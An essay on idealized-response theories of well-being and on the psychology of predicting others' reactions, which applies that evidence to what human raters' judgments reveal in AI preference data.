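John Stuart Mill proposed that people who know two things well are the best judges of which is better. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes his test as holding that x is better for someone than y if she is fully acquainted with both and prefers x for its own sake, leaving morality aside. Later philosophers extended this into the full-information account, which defines a person's good as what she would want if she knew what each option in her life would be like. Henry Sidgwick wrote that she would need "a perfect forecast, emotional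 as well as intellectual".

Sobel, David Velleman, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb all doubted that anyone could have such a forecast of every life open to her. Sobel's example was a person choosing among all her possible first kisses. She would have to know what each would be like as a first kiss, but after a few she could no longer experience another as someone who had never kissed anyone.

The same difficulty affects comparisons between whole lives. Suppose a woman wants to compare a life spent in one village with a life of travel. She has to know how the village seems to someone who has never left it and doesn't wonder what she is missing. She can't see the village that way while she remembers travelling, but she needs that memory to make the comparison. Living each life without memory of the other and leaving notes for a later self wouldn't solve the problem, because the later self would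 have only descriptions, and the point of requiring acquaintance was that descriptions leave something out.

Carlsmith (2021) raises a different worry about full information in *On the limits of idealized values*. A being with full information would need a mind far larger than a human one, and Carlsmith imagines a brain the size of a galaxy. This being might prefer a world of intricate machines to a world of happy puppies, for reasons it could not explain to the person it came from. Carlsmith asks whether someone deciding to put down a dog should consult a godlike mind that had developed from the dog. If not, we need to explain why the human case is different.

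One reply is to idealize the person less. Sobel notes that Williams required only that a person have no false beliefs, and that Lewis required completely accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every truth. The person would then not need a galaxy-sized brain. This reply may also help with first kisses, because people can sometimes imagine an experience without being in a position to have it, as Kauppinen's example of the adult and the frightening film suggests. It is less clear that anyone could accurately imagine a whole life this way. Sobel counts these problems among the serious unanswered objections to defining well-being by hypothetical reactions, though he still thinks accounts of this kind are the most plausible available.

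A preference can be evidence of what someone values even if it isn't based on a perfect forecast. Sobel describes a careful ice cream test in which tasters clear their palates between flavours, are equally hungry for each one, and try them in different orders. Their preferences are good evidence of what they like even though they have tried only a few flavours. The test works because eating vanilla barely changes the taster.

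The more an experience changes people, the harder their reactions to it are to interpret. As an invented example, suppose that 90 per cent of people who valued family life before having a child are glad afterwards that they had one, and so are 80 per cent of those who did not value it. A mother's gladness is then only weak evidence that she valued family life before, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, though it may be excellent evidence of what she values now. So the fact that a childless woman would be glad of a child once she had one is little evidence that she values family life today.

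### Why improve the reactions at all?

A definition that used people's actual reactions would avoid all these problems, but it would make mistakes about value impossible. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) objects to the view that an act is wrong for someone whenever she disapproves of it, because her attitudes would then be infallible and she would have nothing to gain by reflecting on them. People also want things that turn out badly for them. Sobel's example is a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible.

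In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) asked what entitles these theorists to move from actual reactions to improved ones. Someone who wants to know the time has a reason to put a fresh battery in her watch, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would not be a defect. Similarly, it makes sense to improve a person's reactions if they detect values that exist independently of those reactions. But if her reactions make things valuable, it is hard to see what could be wrong with the ones she already has. Hume and Adam Smith faced a version of this problem in justifying their conditions on approval.

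Sobel sets out the answers that Enoch considered. A theorist might say that idealised reactions give more plausible results. Enoch thought this wasn't enough, because many theories could match our judgments equally well, and we would need a further reason to choose one. Lewis had appealed to what people do in practice. When they are unsure whether something is good for them, they try to imagine it more fully. Enoch answered that they do this because they assume, rightly or wrongly, that value is independent of them and that imagination helps them detect it. He allowed that the objection might not apply to someone who wanted to revise the ordinary concept of value instead of describing it.

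Sobel's own answer is that an uninformed desire is, in a sense, not for the thing it seems to be for. The woman wants to marry her sweetheart as she falsely imagines him, and more information would base her desire on what he is really like. The ice cream test shows that people can improve the conditions of a judgment without knowing its result in advance. They can see that a taster shouldn't try the first flavour straight after brushing her teeth, even if they don't know which flavour she will prefer. Sobel adds that full information would be a poor choice for anyone who wanted to rig a theory to produce particular answers, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

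This is a good reason to include information and vivid imagination among the conditions, but a weaker reason to include calm. The defeated squash player may know what a racquet does to a face, and may differ from her ideal self only in being angry. Sobel could say that anger stops her from picturing the injury properly, which is probably true of many angry people. But if she pictures it well and wants it even more, his argument gives her calm reaction no priority over her angry one. Carlsmith similarly asks why a cool hour should count for more than a hot one.

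Donald Hubin, whom Sobel also discusses, relied only on what people actually want for its own sake, and used information to find out how to get it. The woman wants a happy marriage, and information would show her that marrying this man won't give her one. Enoch asked in reply why only some of her actual desires should count. His later reply to Sobel, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, begins with the same complaint that theorists privilege some responses over others.

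Enoch's challenge does not undermine the claim that idealised reactions are evidence. His own example gives a reason to idealise reactions, since a fresh battery makes a watch better evidence of the time. It is hard to know which changes are improvements, because people can check a watch against other clocks but have no separate instrument for measuring values. But a person's values affect what she does in many situations, so an observer can check whether the player's calm or angry reactions better predict how she treats opponents in other weeks. Calm reactions will usually predict this better, because people are seldom as angry as she was after the match. If someone were angry every day, her angry reactions might be the better evidence.

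### Different orders, different values

People acquire many of their values through accidents of timing. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who meets a woman who loves the Stoics, moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. Carlsmith worries that ideal reflection may depend on similar accidents. A person might learn every fact and read every book, and still end up with values that depend on the order she did it in.

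A simple model shows how this could happen. Let a number from 0 to 1 represent how much a woman cares about other people's interests compared with her own, and let her start at 0.5. Whenever she reads an aid worker's memoir, she moves halfway towards 1. Whenever she reads a novel that glorifies selfishness, she moves halfway towards 0. If she reads the memoir first, she rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. If she reads the novel first, she falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. The order in which she reads the two books therefore determines whether she ends up caring more about herself or about others. Alternating between them for years doesn't settle the matter, because she ends up swinging between two thirds after the memoir and one third after the novel.

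Under Bayes' rule, the order in which someone observes evidence about a fixed fact doesn't affect the final odds. So if the order of her reading changes her final view, she is either weighing the books badly or acquiring new values from them.

Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She may regard it as a kind of brainwashing, but if she read it, she would think it had shown her a better way to live. If her values are defined by how she would react under ideal conditions, someone has to decide whether those conditions include reading the novel, and that can be hard to do.

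She could make that decision herself, using her present views about how to reflect. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition relies partly on such views, because it appeals to what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were. But Carlsmith points out that her views about how to reflect may conflict, and that relying on them makes them infallible, when idealising was meant to allow for mistakes.

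Letting a person's improved self decide what she values is circular, because someone must first decide what would count as improving her. The improved self's approval of the process that produced her isn't enough either, since someone brainwashed into devotedly making paperclips might be very grateful to the brainwasher. A clan that judges its own code by its own idea of honour has the same problem.

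Order would matter much less if all reasonable paths led to the same values. Michael Smith holds that fully rational people would converge on the same desires, because each would look for the most unified and justifiable set. Overton replies that many sets of desires might be equally unified, and that a person could revise her desires carefully and still keep some arbitrary ones. Overton's reply seems right, since a taste for gardening and a taste for chess can each fit with everything else a person wants. Carlsmith expects some agreement, since few of a person's possible improved selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, for example. He thinks full convergence is possible but that nobody should assume it.

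A person's considered verdict can be evidence of what she values even if it partly depends on the order in which she thinks things through. Suppose that 80 per cent of the possible orders would lead her to endorse a value she already holds, and 30 per cent would lead her to endorse one she doesn't. If the order is random, she is about 2.7 times as likely to endorse a value if she holds it than if she doesn't. That ratio falls towards 1 if someone who wants a particular verdict picks the order, because he may be able to get that verdict whatever she values. Anyone who uses her verdict as evidence therefore also needs to know who chose the order.

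Reflection can also create a value where there was none. A woman torn between becoming a doctor and entering a convent may not value either life more until she chooses one. An accurate prediction of her choice would be evidence of what she will come to value, but not of a preference she already has. Carlsmith thinks that such choices occur throughout reflection, and that a person is free to reject whatever self her reflection would produce. One of Carlsmith's friends was distressed to think that his own ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. His distress is an actual reaction, and it is better evidence of what he values now than anything that villainous self would want.

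## How accurately do people imagine reactions they are not having?

Adam Smith's conditional sympathy and Lewis's definition of value both depend on how well people can predict reactions they are not having. Psychologists have tested this by comparing predictions with what people in the situation feel or choose.

### Thirst and stage fright

People judge what others feel partly by what they feel themselves. Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein (2003), in *Social projection of transient drive states*, asked people at a gym to picture hikers lost without food or water. Compared with people about to exercise, those who had just finished were more likely to think thirst would bother the hikers more than hunger. Both groups pictured the same situation, so the difference came from the participants' own thirst.

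Psychologists call it projection when people use their own reaction to estimate someone else's. Ahn et al. (2015) cite a 1931 study in which Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport noticed that students who admitted to more cheating in an exam also believed that others had cheated more.

Other researchers have replicated the result for bodily states. Ed O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth found that people standing outside in winter overestimated how much the cold bothered others, and that people who had eaten salty snacks without water overestimated others' thirst (reported in Bownds, 2012, *we dont project our visceral states*). Both effects disappeared when the participants judged someone whose politics they opposed. *Projection of visceral needs* (Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer, 2017) describes two further studies, in which people projected their thirst onto others more when they were very thirsty and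 had not yet drunk anything. Similarity to the other person also affected how much they projected.

Someone who doesn't project her own feelings onto her political opponents isn't necessarily more accurate about them. A person who is shivering has just learned something true about being cold, but she ignores it when she thinks about people she disagrees with.

People make similar mistakes about their own future reactions. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen asked people to choose in advance between fruit and junk food. Their hunger when they chose affected what they picked, even though they might be more or less hungry when the food arrived. Loewenstein calls this failure to anticipate the effects of a different state an empathy gap.

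Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning measured an empathy gap for embarrassment among students in large lecture classes in *The illusion of courage in social predictions* (2005). In one experiment, 174 students considered miming something, such as a blender or a stapler, in front of the class. In another, 270 students considered dancing alone on stage for a minute to the song "Super Freak". The researchers told a random half of each class that they might really have to perform if they agreed, and told the rest that the question was hypothetical. All the students gave the lowest payment they would accept to perform and predicted the lowest that students facing the real choice would accept.

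| Average lowest payment | Miming | Dancing |
|---|---|---|
| Students facing the real choice, for themselves | $19.61 | $52.88 |
| Students facing a hypothetical choice, for themselves | $11.24 | $21.07 |
| Students facing the real choice, predicting others | $11.32 | $19.22 |
| Students facing a hypothetical choice, predicting others | $8.57 | $12.71 |

Psychologists often report the size of an effect as d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The gap between hypothetical and real prices was moderate, with d of 0.43 for miming and 0.42 for dancing. Students facing a hypothetical choice also predicted other people's prices, and these predictions fell further below the real prices, with d of about 0.7 in both experiments.

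The students also said whether they would dance for $5. Only 8 per cent of those facing the real choice agreed, but 31 per cent of those facing a hypothetical one said they would. Even if everyone who would really have danced said so, nearly three quarters of the people who said yes were wrong about themselves. Their answers were still some evidence. At best, a yes had a likelihood ratio of about 4, which would raise the probability that someone was willing from 8 per cent to about a quarter.

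These errors affect whom people condemn. Suppose a host mocks an absent neighbour's stammer and one guest, who hates the joke, says nothing. Someone who hears about it later imagines that she would have objected, so she disapproves of the guest's silence. Many people who imagine this would have stayed silent too. Her disapproval is good evidence that she wants people to speak up, but weaker evidence that she would do so herself.

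Students who faced a real dance reported thinking less about the money, relative to being judged by the audience, than the calm students did. A calm person may therefore know all the relevant facts about a performance and still weigh them wrongly. Medical Xpress (2012) describes a later study in which students who watched film clips that made them frightened or angry predicted their own reluctance to perform much more accurately, which suggests that being calm contributed to the inaccurate predictions.

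Van Boven and colleagues think that people predict someone else's reaction by first predicting their own, then adjusting for how they think the other person differs. In the dancing experiment, students' predictions of another student's price were closely related to their own price. Once the analysis allowed for this, the predictions had no clear relation to how much the students thought the other student worried about the audience. The students may have wanted their answers on one questionnaire to be consistent, which would exaggerate the pattern. But the pattern suggests that when people try to judge a frightened person, they mostly imagine themselves in that person's place instead of imagining being that person.

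### How long does a misfortune hurt?

Affective forecasting is the prediction of one's own future feelings. Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, who did much of the early research on it, argued that people usually overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), they and three colleagues compared assistant professors with people whose university had already decided whether to give them tenure. The assistant professors expected that being denied tenure would make them much less happy for years, but the people who had been denied it were not reliably less happy than those who had received it.

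Adam Smith thought that when we judge someone, the feelings we imagine are always weaker than that person's own. This fits the students who underestimated stage fright, but not the assistant professors, who imagined more unhappiness than being denied tenure seems to cause. Timing may explain the difference. Calm people underestimate how strongly fear will affect them when they have to act, but people imagining a lasting misfortune tend to picture its beginning and forget how much they will get used to.

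Linda Levine and colleagues argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that part of the overestimate comes from how researchers ask their questions. Suppose researchers ask a student to predict how she will feel in general a week after failing an exam. She will probably think they are asking how she will feel about failing. A week after she fails, they ask how she feels but don't mention the exam, so her answer also reflects her lunch and her friends. Levine and her colleagues found that people accurately predicted their feelings about an election result and an exam grade, but overestimated how these events would affect their feelings in general.

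Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that the critics had overlooked many relevant studies, and that people still overestimate their feelings in studies without this flaw. The flaw probably explains some of the overestimate, but not all. If people already knew how quickly they adapt, misreading a question would be unlikely to make them predict that a misfortune will hurt for years.

The dispute also affects how to interpret judgments of how people grieve. An observer may imagine quite accurately what a mourner feels when he thinks about his father, but know little about what he feels the rest of the week. If she sees him joking with a colleague a month after the funeral, she may wrongly conclude that he didn't love his father. Her disapproval would then come from a mistake about how grief usually goes, and she could value family loyalty as much as he does.

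### Healthy people and dialysis patients

Healthy people generally expect serious illness to be worse than patients say it is. In a 1978 study by Sackett and Torrance, patients on dialysis, which filters the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39. Peter Ubel and others have since studied why such gaps occur.

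The error might be in the patients' ratings. Patients may exaggerate their wellbeing to please the people who care for them, or remember a few good moments better than long stretches of mild misery. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) tested this by measuring patients' moods as they went about their lives. They recruited 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people matched for age, sex, race and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random times, and they recorded what their mood had been just before each beep.

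On a scale from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant), the patients averaged 0.70 and the healthy people 0.83, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study had a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.23, and its figures are compatible with anything from no difference to one of about 0.3. The two groups also reported similar levels of pain, tiredness and satisfaction with life. Patients had to be well enough to answer the computer for a week, so the sample may have left out some of the unhappiest patients.

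The healthy people also estimated how often they would be in each mood if they had been on dialysis for at least a year, and they did not anticipate how well patients adapt. Levine's criticism is weaker here because the healthy people divided a typical week among five moods, and they are unlikely to have mistaken that task for a question about how they would feel about having kidney failure.

Riis and colleagues also found that the healthy people underestimated their own moods, both when they described a typical week and when they recalled the week they had just had. The patients were accurate about both. Some of the gap may therefore arise because healthy people underestimate everyone's moods, including their own. Another popular explanation is that people asked about an illness think only about what it would change and forget what would stay the same, such as their friends. Riis and colleagues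 cite evidence from Ubel and others against this explanation.

### Do healthy people see a loss that patients have stopped noticing?

A defender of the healthy judges could accept these results but deny that mood determines how bad an illness is. Dialysis usually takes about three hours, three times a week, and patients have to limit what they eat and drink. A patient who has stopped minding this has still lost time and freedom. Adam Smith's man who has lost his reason is cheerful too, but few people would conclude that he has lost nothing.

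Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, distinguish the weight people give an outcome when they choose from how it feels to live with it. The two can differ when people adapt. Someone on dialysis might feel as cheerful as her neighbours and still give up a great deal for working kidneys. Her mood and her choice would both be evidence of what she values, but her mood wouldn't show how much weight she gives to having working kidneys.

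A study of colostomy patients gives the defence some support. A colostomy is an operation that makes an opening in the abdomen for waste to leave the body, and surgeons can sometimes reverse it. In *Happily Hopeless*, Dylan Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed patients for six months, starting a week after surgery. Patients with permanent colostomies adapted, but those whose colostomies might be reversed did not. Both groups were living with a colostomy, so the difference in their moods probably depended on what they hoped for. Someone who is content without something may therefore have valued it and given up hope of having it.

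The Psychologist reports that dialysis patients predicted they would be in a much better mood if they had never been ill. But matched healthy people were not measurably happier than the patients, so the patients seem to have underestimated how much people adapt, just as the healthy people did. A defender might still take the prediction as proof that patients also see the loss, since they have usually lived in both conditions, but the patients were predicting their moods, and the comparison with healthy people does not support that prediction.

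The defence works only for judges who care about something besides mood. Suppose a healthy woman says that a life on dialysis would be terrible, and someone shows her how patients' moods compare with other people's. If she changes her mind, her verdict came from a wrong guess about patients' moods and was poor evidence of what she values. If she still says it would be terrible because she couldn't travel freely, that is good evidence that she values her freedom, though not that any particular patient values freedom as much as she does.

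### Predicting one particular person

Doctors often treat patients who are too ill to say what they want. They usually ask a relative, or someone the patient has named, to choose as the patient would have chosen. This standard, called substituted judgment, requires the kind of imagination Adam Smith described when he tried to picture what he would suffer if he were really the bereaved father.

In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. The studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said what they would want in hypothetical medical situations, and surrogates tried to predict their answers. Surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. A review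 by Meeker and Jezewski similarly found low to moderate accuracy in studies of this kind.

If surrogates were equally accurate about patients who wanted a treatment and patients who didn't, 68 per cent accuracy would give their answers a likelihood ratio of 0.68/0.32, or about 2.1. But if 70 per cent of patients wanted a treatment, a surrogate who always said yes would be right 70 per cent of the time and would provide no evidence about what any individual patient wanted.

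Surrogates can also be marked wrong when the patient is mistaken, because the "correct" answer in these studies is usually the patient's own prediction of what she would want in a condition she isn't in. In *Can surrogates really know patients' wishes?*, David Wendler, one of the review's authors, says that surrogates have most trouble with situations that radically change how a patient thinks, and that people are also unsure what they themselves would want if, for example, they had Alzheimer's disease. A husband who fails to predict his wife's answer about dementia might still be right about what she would want once she had it.

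In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) report the most thorough test of whether imagining someone else's point of view improves accuracy. They first asked 336 people whether taking another person's perspective helps you understand them, and 68 per cent predicted that it would improve performance on various tests. They then ran 25 experiments. In most of the first 15, participants identified strangers' emotions from faces, eyes or postures, or tried to spot fake smiles and lies. In later experiments, most participants predicted someone's opinions or tastes, often a romantic partner's.

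Across all the experiments, people told to take the other person's perspective were slightly less accurate than people given no such instruction (average d = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.32 to −0.13). Many individual experiments showed no clear difference. Those given the instruction reported trying harder to adopt the other person's perspective, so the result was not due to people ignoring the instruction.

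The last experiment compared imagining with asking. In each of 104 couples, who had been together for an average of ten years, one partner predicted how much the other would agree with 20 statements, on a scale from −3 to 3. People who used whatever strategy they liked were wrong by an average of 1.46 points per statement. Those who first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view were wrong by 1.71 points. Those who spent the five minutes asking their partner about the statements were wrong by 0.88 points.

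Asking people what they think naturally helps to predict what they will say a few minutes later. But predictors who had asked about every statement were not significantly more confident than those who had only imagined their partner's day. Across all the groups, people thought they had predicted about 14 of the 20 answers exactly, when they had predicted about 6. A judge's confidence that she knows how someone feels is therefore poor evidence that she does.

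When couples had discussed only half of the statements, their predictions improved only for that half. This is less surprising because Eyal and colleagues had chosen statements that were largely unrelated to each other. The result may still help explain why earlier conversations didn't make surrogates more accurate, since a couple may have discussed life support but never dialysis.

These experiments show that a deliberate extra effort to imagine what someone else thinks doesn't reliably help. They don't show that imagination is useless, because people in the comparison groups were also trying to work out what someone else thought and probably used some imagination to do it. The extra effort can reduce projection, but projecting isn't always a mistake. Eyal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences more accurately if they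 had given their own.

Adam Smith's view that sympathy depends more on the situation than on signs of feeling has better support. In another experiment that Eyal and colleagues describe, people guessed how someone had reacted to a series of pictures. They were much more accurate when they saw the same pictures than when they watched a video of the person's face. But they did not have to imagine the pictures, whereas a passer-by who hears that a stranger has lost his father has to imagine the stranger's situation.

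### Noise, projection and shared bias

Inaccurate imagination weakens approval as evidence in different ways, depending on the kind of error. A simple model separates them:

judge's estimate = (1 − w) × actor's reaction + w × judge's own reaction + b + noise

Here w is how much the judge projects, from 0 to 1, and b is a bias that all judges share. The noise varies randomly between judges.

Suppose a guest stayed silent after his host's joke, and his fear of objecting was 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Several people hear about it later, and each approves of his silence if they think his fear was above 6. If the only errors in their estimates are random, with a typical size of 2, each person has about an 84 per cent chance of approving. Any single verdict may be wrong, but the majority verdict becomes more reliable as more people judge.

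Now suppose the judges also project. They are calm, with a fear of 2, and their own fear counts for a quarter of each estimate. Their average estimate falls to 6.5, and only about 60 per cent of them approve. Adding more calm judges wouldn't help, because each would make the same mistake. The experiment with the film clips suggests that judges who were nervous about something might help.

Finally, suppose that everyone also underestimates other people's fear of embarrassment by one point. Such a bias is plausible, because even the students who faced a real performance thought that others would ask for less money than they themselves would. The average estimate falls to 5.5, and about 60 per cent of the judges condemn the guest. A majority of ten judges might still approve by luck, but a majority of a thousand would almost certainly condemn him, and its size would make the mistake look well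 supported.

When people project their own reactions onto someone else, their approval becomes weaker evidence about that person but can become stronger evidence about themselves. A rater who likes spicy food and marks a bland recipe as bad for every user clearly reveals her own taste. But people also project thirst, cold and calm, which are not values. If she marked down a hot soup recipe because her office was stifling, her disapproval would show only how she felt that afternoon. An observer could check whether the heat was the reason by asking her again on a cold day.

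A shared bias is harder to detect because the judges agree with each other and give the same answer when asked again. Healthy people's low ratings of life on dialysis looked like a reasonable consensus, and a larger survey of healthy people would probably have confirmed it. Researchers found the error by asking patients several times a day for a week how they felt.

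## What are raters reporting when they judge an AI system's answers?

Researchers could correct healthy people's guesses about dialysis because patients had reported their own moods, but an AI developer often has only its raters' verdicts. Those verdicts are evidence of different things depending on the question the developer asked. Some developers ask raters which answer they like, others ask which answer the user would want, and others ask whether an answer meets a rule.

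### What counts as helpful

When OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it hired people to compare answers the model had given to requests, most of them from OpenAI's customers. Long Ouyang and colleagues published part of the raters' instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The instructions defined a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention and helps with the user's task. Raters had to give credit for answering the question a user meant to ask, even if it was badly worded, and they could not assume that "football" meant the American game.

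Under these instructions, the rater with no religion should mark the Ramadan meal plan as good, because the question is about what the user wants. But she has to work out his intention from a few lines of text. In one of OpenAI's test sets, raters recorded the intention as unclear for 7.9 per cent of requests.

A year later, Lambert's *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (2023) adapted OpenAI's guidelines but defined "helpful" as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". Lambert asked raters to think about which response they would prefer to get from the chatbot. The instructions don't specify whether the rater should imagine receiving the meal plan as herself or as the user who asked for it. Lambert also told raters to do some light research on unfamiliar topics or skip them, which suggests that he wanted them to imagine being the user, since people don't need to research their own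 tastes. But he left the choice to the rater, and the recorded score doesn't show whose position she imagined.

Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a sample from a company that supplies training data, make the rater the user. She writes a request on an assigned topic, then ranks the answers by how well they follow her instructions and help with her task. A rater assigned personal finance may ask how to save for a house she has no plans to buy. She knows what the imaginary buyer wants because she invented him, but she isn't reporting what she wants herself.

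Raters also have to decide what to do when an answer is helpful but false or harmful. Mercor puts helpfulness first, then accuracy, then harmlessness. OpenAI had its raters put helpfulness to the user first when they were producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks in the final evaluations. Suppose a user asks for a letter that blames a missed deadline on an illness he never had. A rater could prefer a convincing letter when producing training data and mark it down in the final evaluation without changing her mind about lying.

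OpenAI also screened its raters with a test that compared candidates' judgments with those of its own researchers on which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. It aimed for about 75 per cent agreement on each, so people who disagreed more often were less likely to be hired. Some of the agreement among the raters therefore results from how OpenAI chose them, and would have existed even if the wider public were divided.

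*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* found in a human study that raters' beliefs about a system's capabilities also significantly change which behaviour they prefer, and that simple interventions can change those beliefs. For example, a travel-booking system might offer two itineraries, one of them cheaper but with tight connections. A rater who thinks the system can rebook a missed flight within minutes may prefer the cheaper one, while another who doubts this may prefer the slower one, even though both care equally about money and about arriving on time.

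### How the question changes the verdict

In a 2022 experiment, Paul Röttger and colleagues showed 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. They asked one group whether they personally felt each post was hateful. They gave another group detailed guidelines and asked whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. They asked a control group the same question but gave them only a short definition.

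Röttger and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.20 for people giving their own opinion and 0.78 for people following detailed guidelines. If "hateful" and "not hateful" were equally common answers, two people chosen at random would agree on 60 per cent of posts in the opinion group and 89 per cent in the guidelines group. Kappa was only 0.15 in the control group, where people were asked for an objective judgment without detailed guidelines, so asking for objectivity was not enough to produce agreement.

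Companies often treat agreement among raters as a sign of good data, and it is one if they want to know whether a post breaks a rule. But when raters agree more because they follow the same guidelines, the extra agreement can't be evidence that their values are alike, since the guidelines presumably did not change anyone's values. A rater who finds a post repulsive and one who finds it harmless will both mark it as hateful if it clearly meets the criteria, so the mark is almost no evidence of what either of them cares about.

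Röttger and colleagues call the request for personal opinions "descriptive" and the request to apply guidelines "prescriptive". In a 2023 study, Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues instead use "descriptive" to mean stating facts without judging them. They showed participants material that might break a rule, such as photographs of dogs that might violate a building's ban on aggressive dogs. Some participants knew the rule and judged whether each dog broke it. Others did not know the rule and reported only whether certain features were present, such as an aggressive appearance. The researchers then applied the rule to these factual answers themselves.

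The researchers found more rule violations in all four categories (dogs, clothes, meals and online comments) when they inferred violations from people's factual answers than when people judged violations directly. The gap ranged from about 8 per cent for a dress code to about 20 per cent for the dogs. People seem more reluctant to say that a rule has been broken than to say that a feature is present, perhaps because they know that a violation has consequences for somebody.

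A developer could make the same mistake with a checklist. Suppose raters record whether an answer mentions a weapon, and the developer counts every answer that does as harmful. An answer about a museum's sword collection would then count as harmful, even if no rater would have condemned it. Balagopalan and colleagues also found that models trained on the factual labels judged violations less accurately than models trained on people's direct judgments.

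Tharindu Weerasooriya and colleagues (2023) showed comments on American political news to Republicans, Democrats and independents. Participants said whether each comment offended them, and whether it would offend people with other political allegiances. The researchers called the predicted reaction vicarious offence. They concluded that neither people nor language models could reliably predict how raters with different politics would respond.

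This is what we would expect from the experiments on perspective-taking. People also project less of their own reaction onto political opponents, so a Democrat's prediction of what would offend Republicans may depend more on what she thinks Republicans are like than on her own feelings. If a company asks her for that prediction, her answer is weak evidence of what offends Republicans, and weaker evidence of what offends her than if the company had asked her directly.

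### Do harm ratings express values?

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked people about values more directly. One hundred people rated the same 150 requests to AI systems from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). The example for 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was a request for help with trafficking children. Participants were asked to use their own values and judgment for ratings in between.

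Participants also completed questionnaires about their guiding values, moral outlook and empathy. If the ratings expressed values, these traits should help predict the ratings. They helped only slightly, explaining 2.3 per cent of the variation, or 6.9 per cent once the analysis allowed for combinations of traits. Features of the requests explained 27 per cent.

Li and colleagues point out that the design limits how much raters' traits could explain, because most of the variation in ratings is between requests. Almost everyone will rate a question about the weather as less harmful than one about trafficking, whatever they value. The questionnaires were also short, and the analysis reduced them to three rather vague factors, so they may have missed values that affected the ratings. Even so, an observer could learn very little about a person from a single harm rating.

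Experience of online abuse and frequent use of social media most strongly predicted higher ratings. Someone who has received threats may rate a request for a stranger's address as more harmful because she knows what can happen next. Another person may care just as much about the stranger but think the request is innocent. Their ratings would differ because of what they believe, as with the travel itineraries.

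Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) looked for values in the answers that people had rated. In *Value Imprint*, they classified 6,501 texts from a dataset of comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic. They assigned 37 per cent to information seeking and 31 per cent to wisdom and knowledge, but only 3 per cent to justice and human or animal rights. Because they analysed rejected answers along with chosen ones, these percentages mainly show what people ask chatbots about. If information seeking is equally common in both groups, choosing an answer is no evidence that a rater values information seeking.

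### Asking the same rater twice

A rater who prefers one of two answers should usually choose it again when asked later. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test of this in a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user. Participants chose which of two answers they would prefer to receive. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again and chose the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons.

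The raters repeated 74 per cent of the choices in which they had first called one answer much better, and 59 per cent of those in which they had called it slightly better. With only 29 slight preferences, 59 per cent is compatible with guessing, which would give about 50 per cent if raters could not declare a tie. The researchers decided to test their models only on the strong preferences.

The 68 per cent figure has at least two explanations. Raters may guess on a share q of the pairs and always make the same choice on the rest. They would then agree with themselves on 1 − q/2 of the pairs, so 68 per cent agreement means that q is 0.64, and nearly two thirds of the verdicts are worthless because they are guesses. Or raters may have a mild preference on every pair and choose the answer they favour with probability p each time. Their agreement would then be p² + (1 − p)², so 68 per cent means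 that p is 0.8. In that case every verdict is useful, because a rater is four times as likely to choose the answer she favours as the other one.

Having raters judge each pair more times hardly helps to decide between these explanations. If each rater judged every pair four times, she would make the same choice every time on 44 per cent of pairs under the guessing explanation and on 41 per cent under the other. An observer needs other evidence, such as whether the answers differ in a way the rater could care about.

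In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped some of the participants' preferences between texts, and participants did not notice 91 per cent of the swaps. Psychologists call this choice blindness. Wu argues that it challenges the assumption that raters' preferences reflect stable internal states.

The result is striking, but it may reflect memory more than preference. Someone who has compared a dozen unfamiliar texts may forget which one she chose and still choose it again on rereading them. The test after three days is better evidence of whether people would make the same choice again, but it involved far too few people to settle the question.

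A rater can also be consistent for a bad reason. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggested that distressing work affects verdicts. If it does, a rater who judges the same pair of answers at the end of two equally bad shifts may give the same verdict only because she was in the same mood both times.

### From no attitude to a genuine preference

Ghafouri and colleagues go further than any of these studies in sorting ratings by what they reveal. They place ratings on a spectrum from non-attitudes to genuine preferences, with constructed preferences in between. A rater forms a constructed preference on the spot from whatever she happens to notice, so it gives some evidence of what she cares about but may change with the wording. Genuine preferences are fairly stable, although some are still unsettled. They also identify measurement artefacts, which are ratings that reflect a misunderstanding or a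 lapse of attention.

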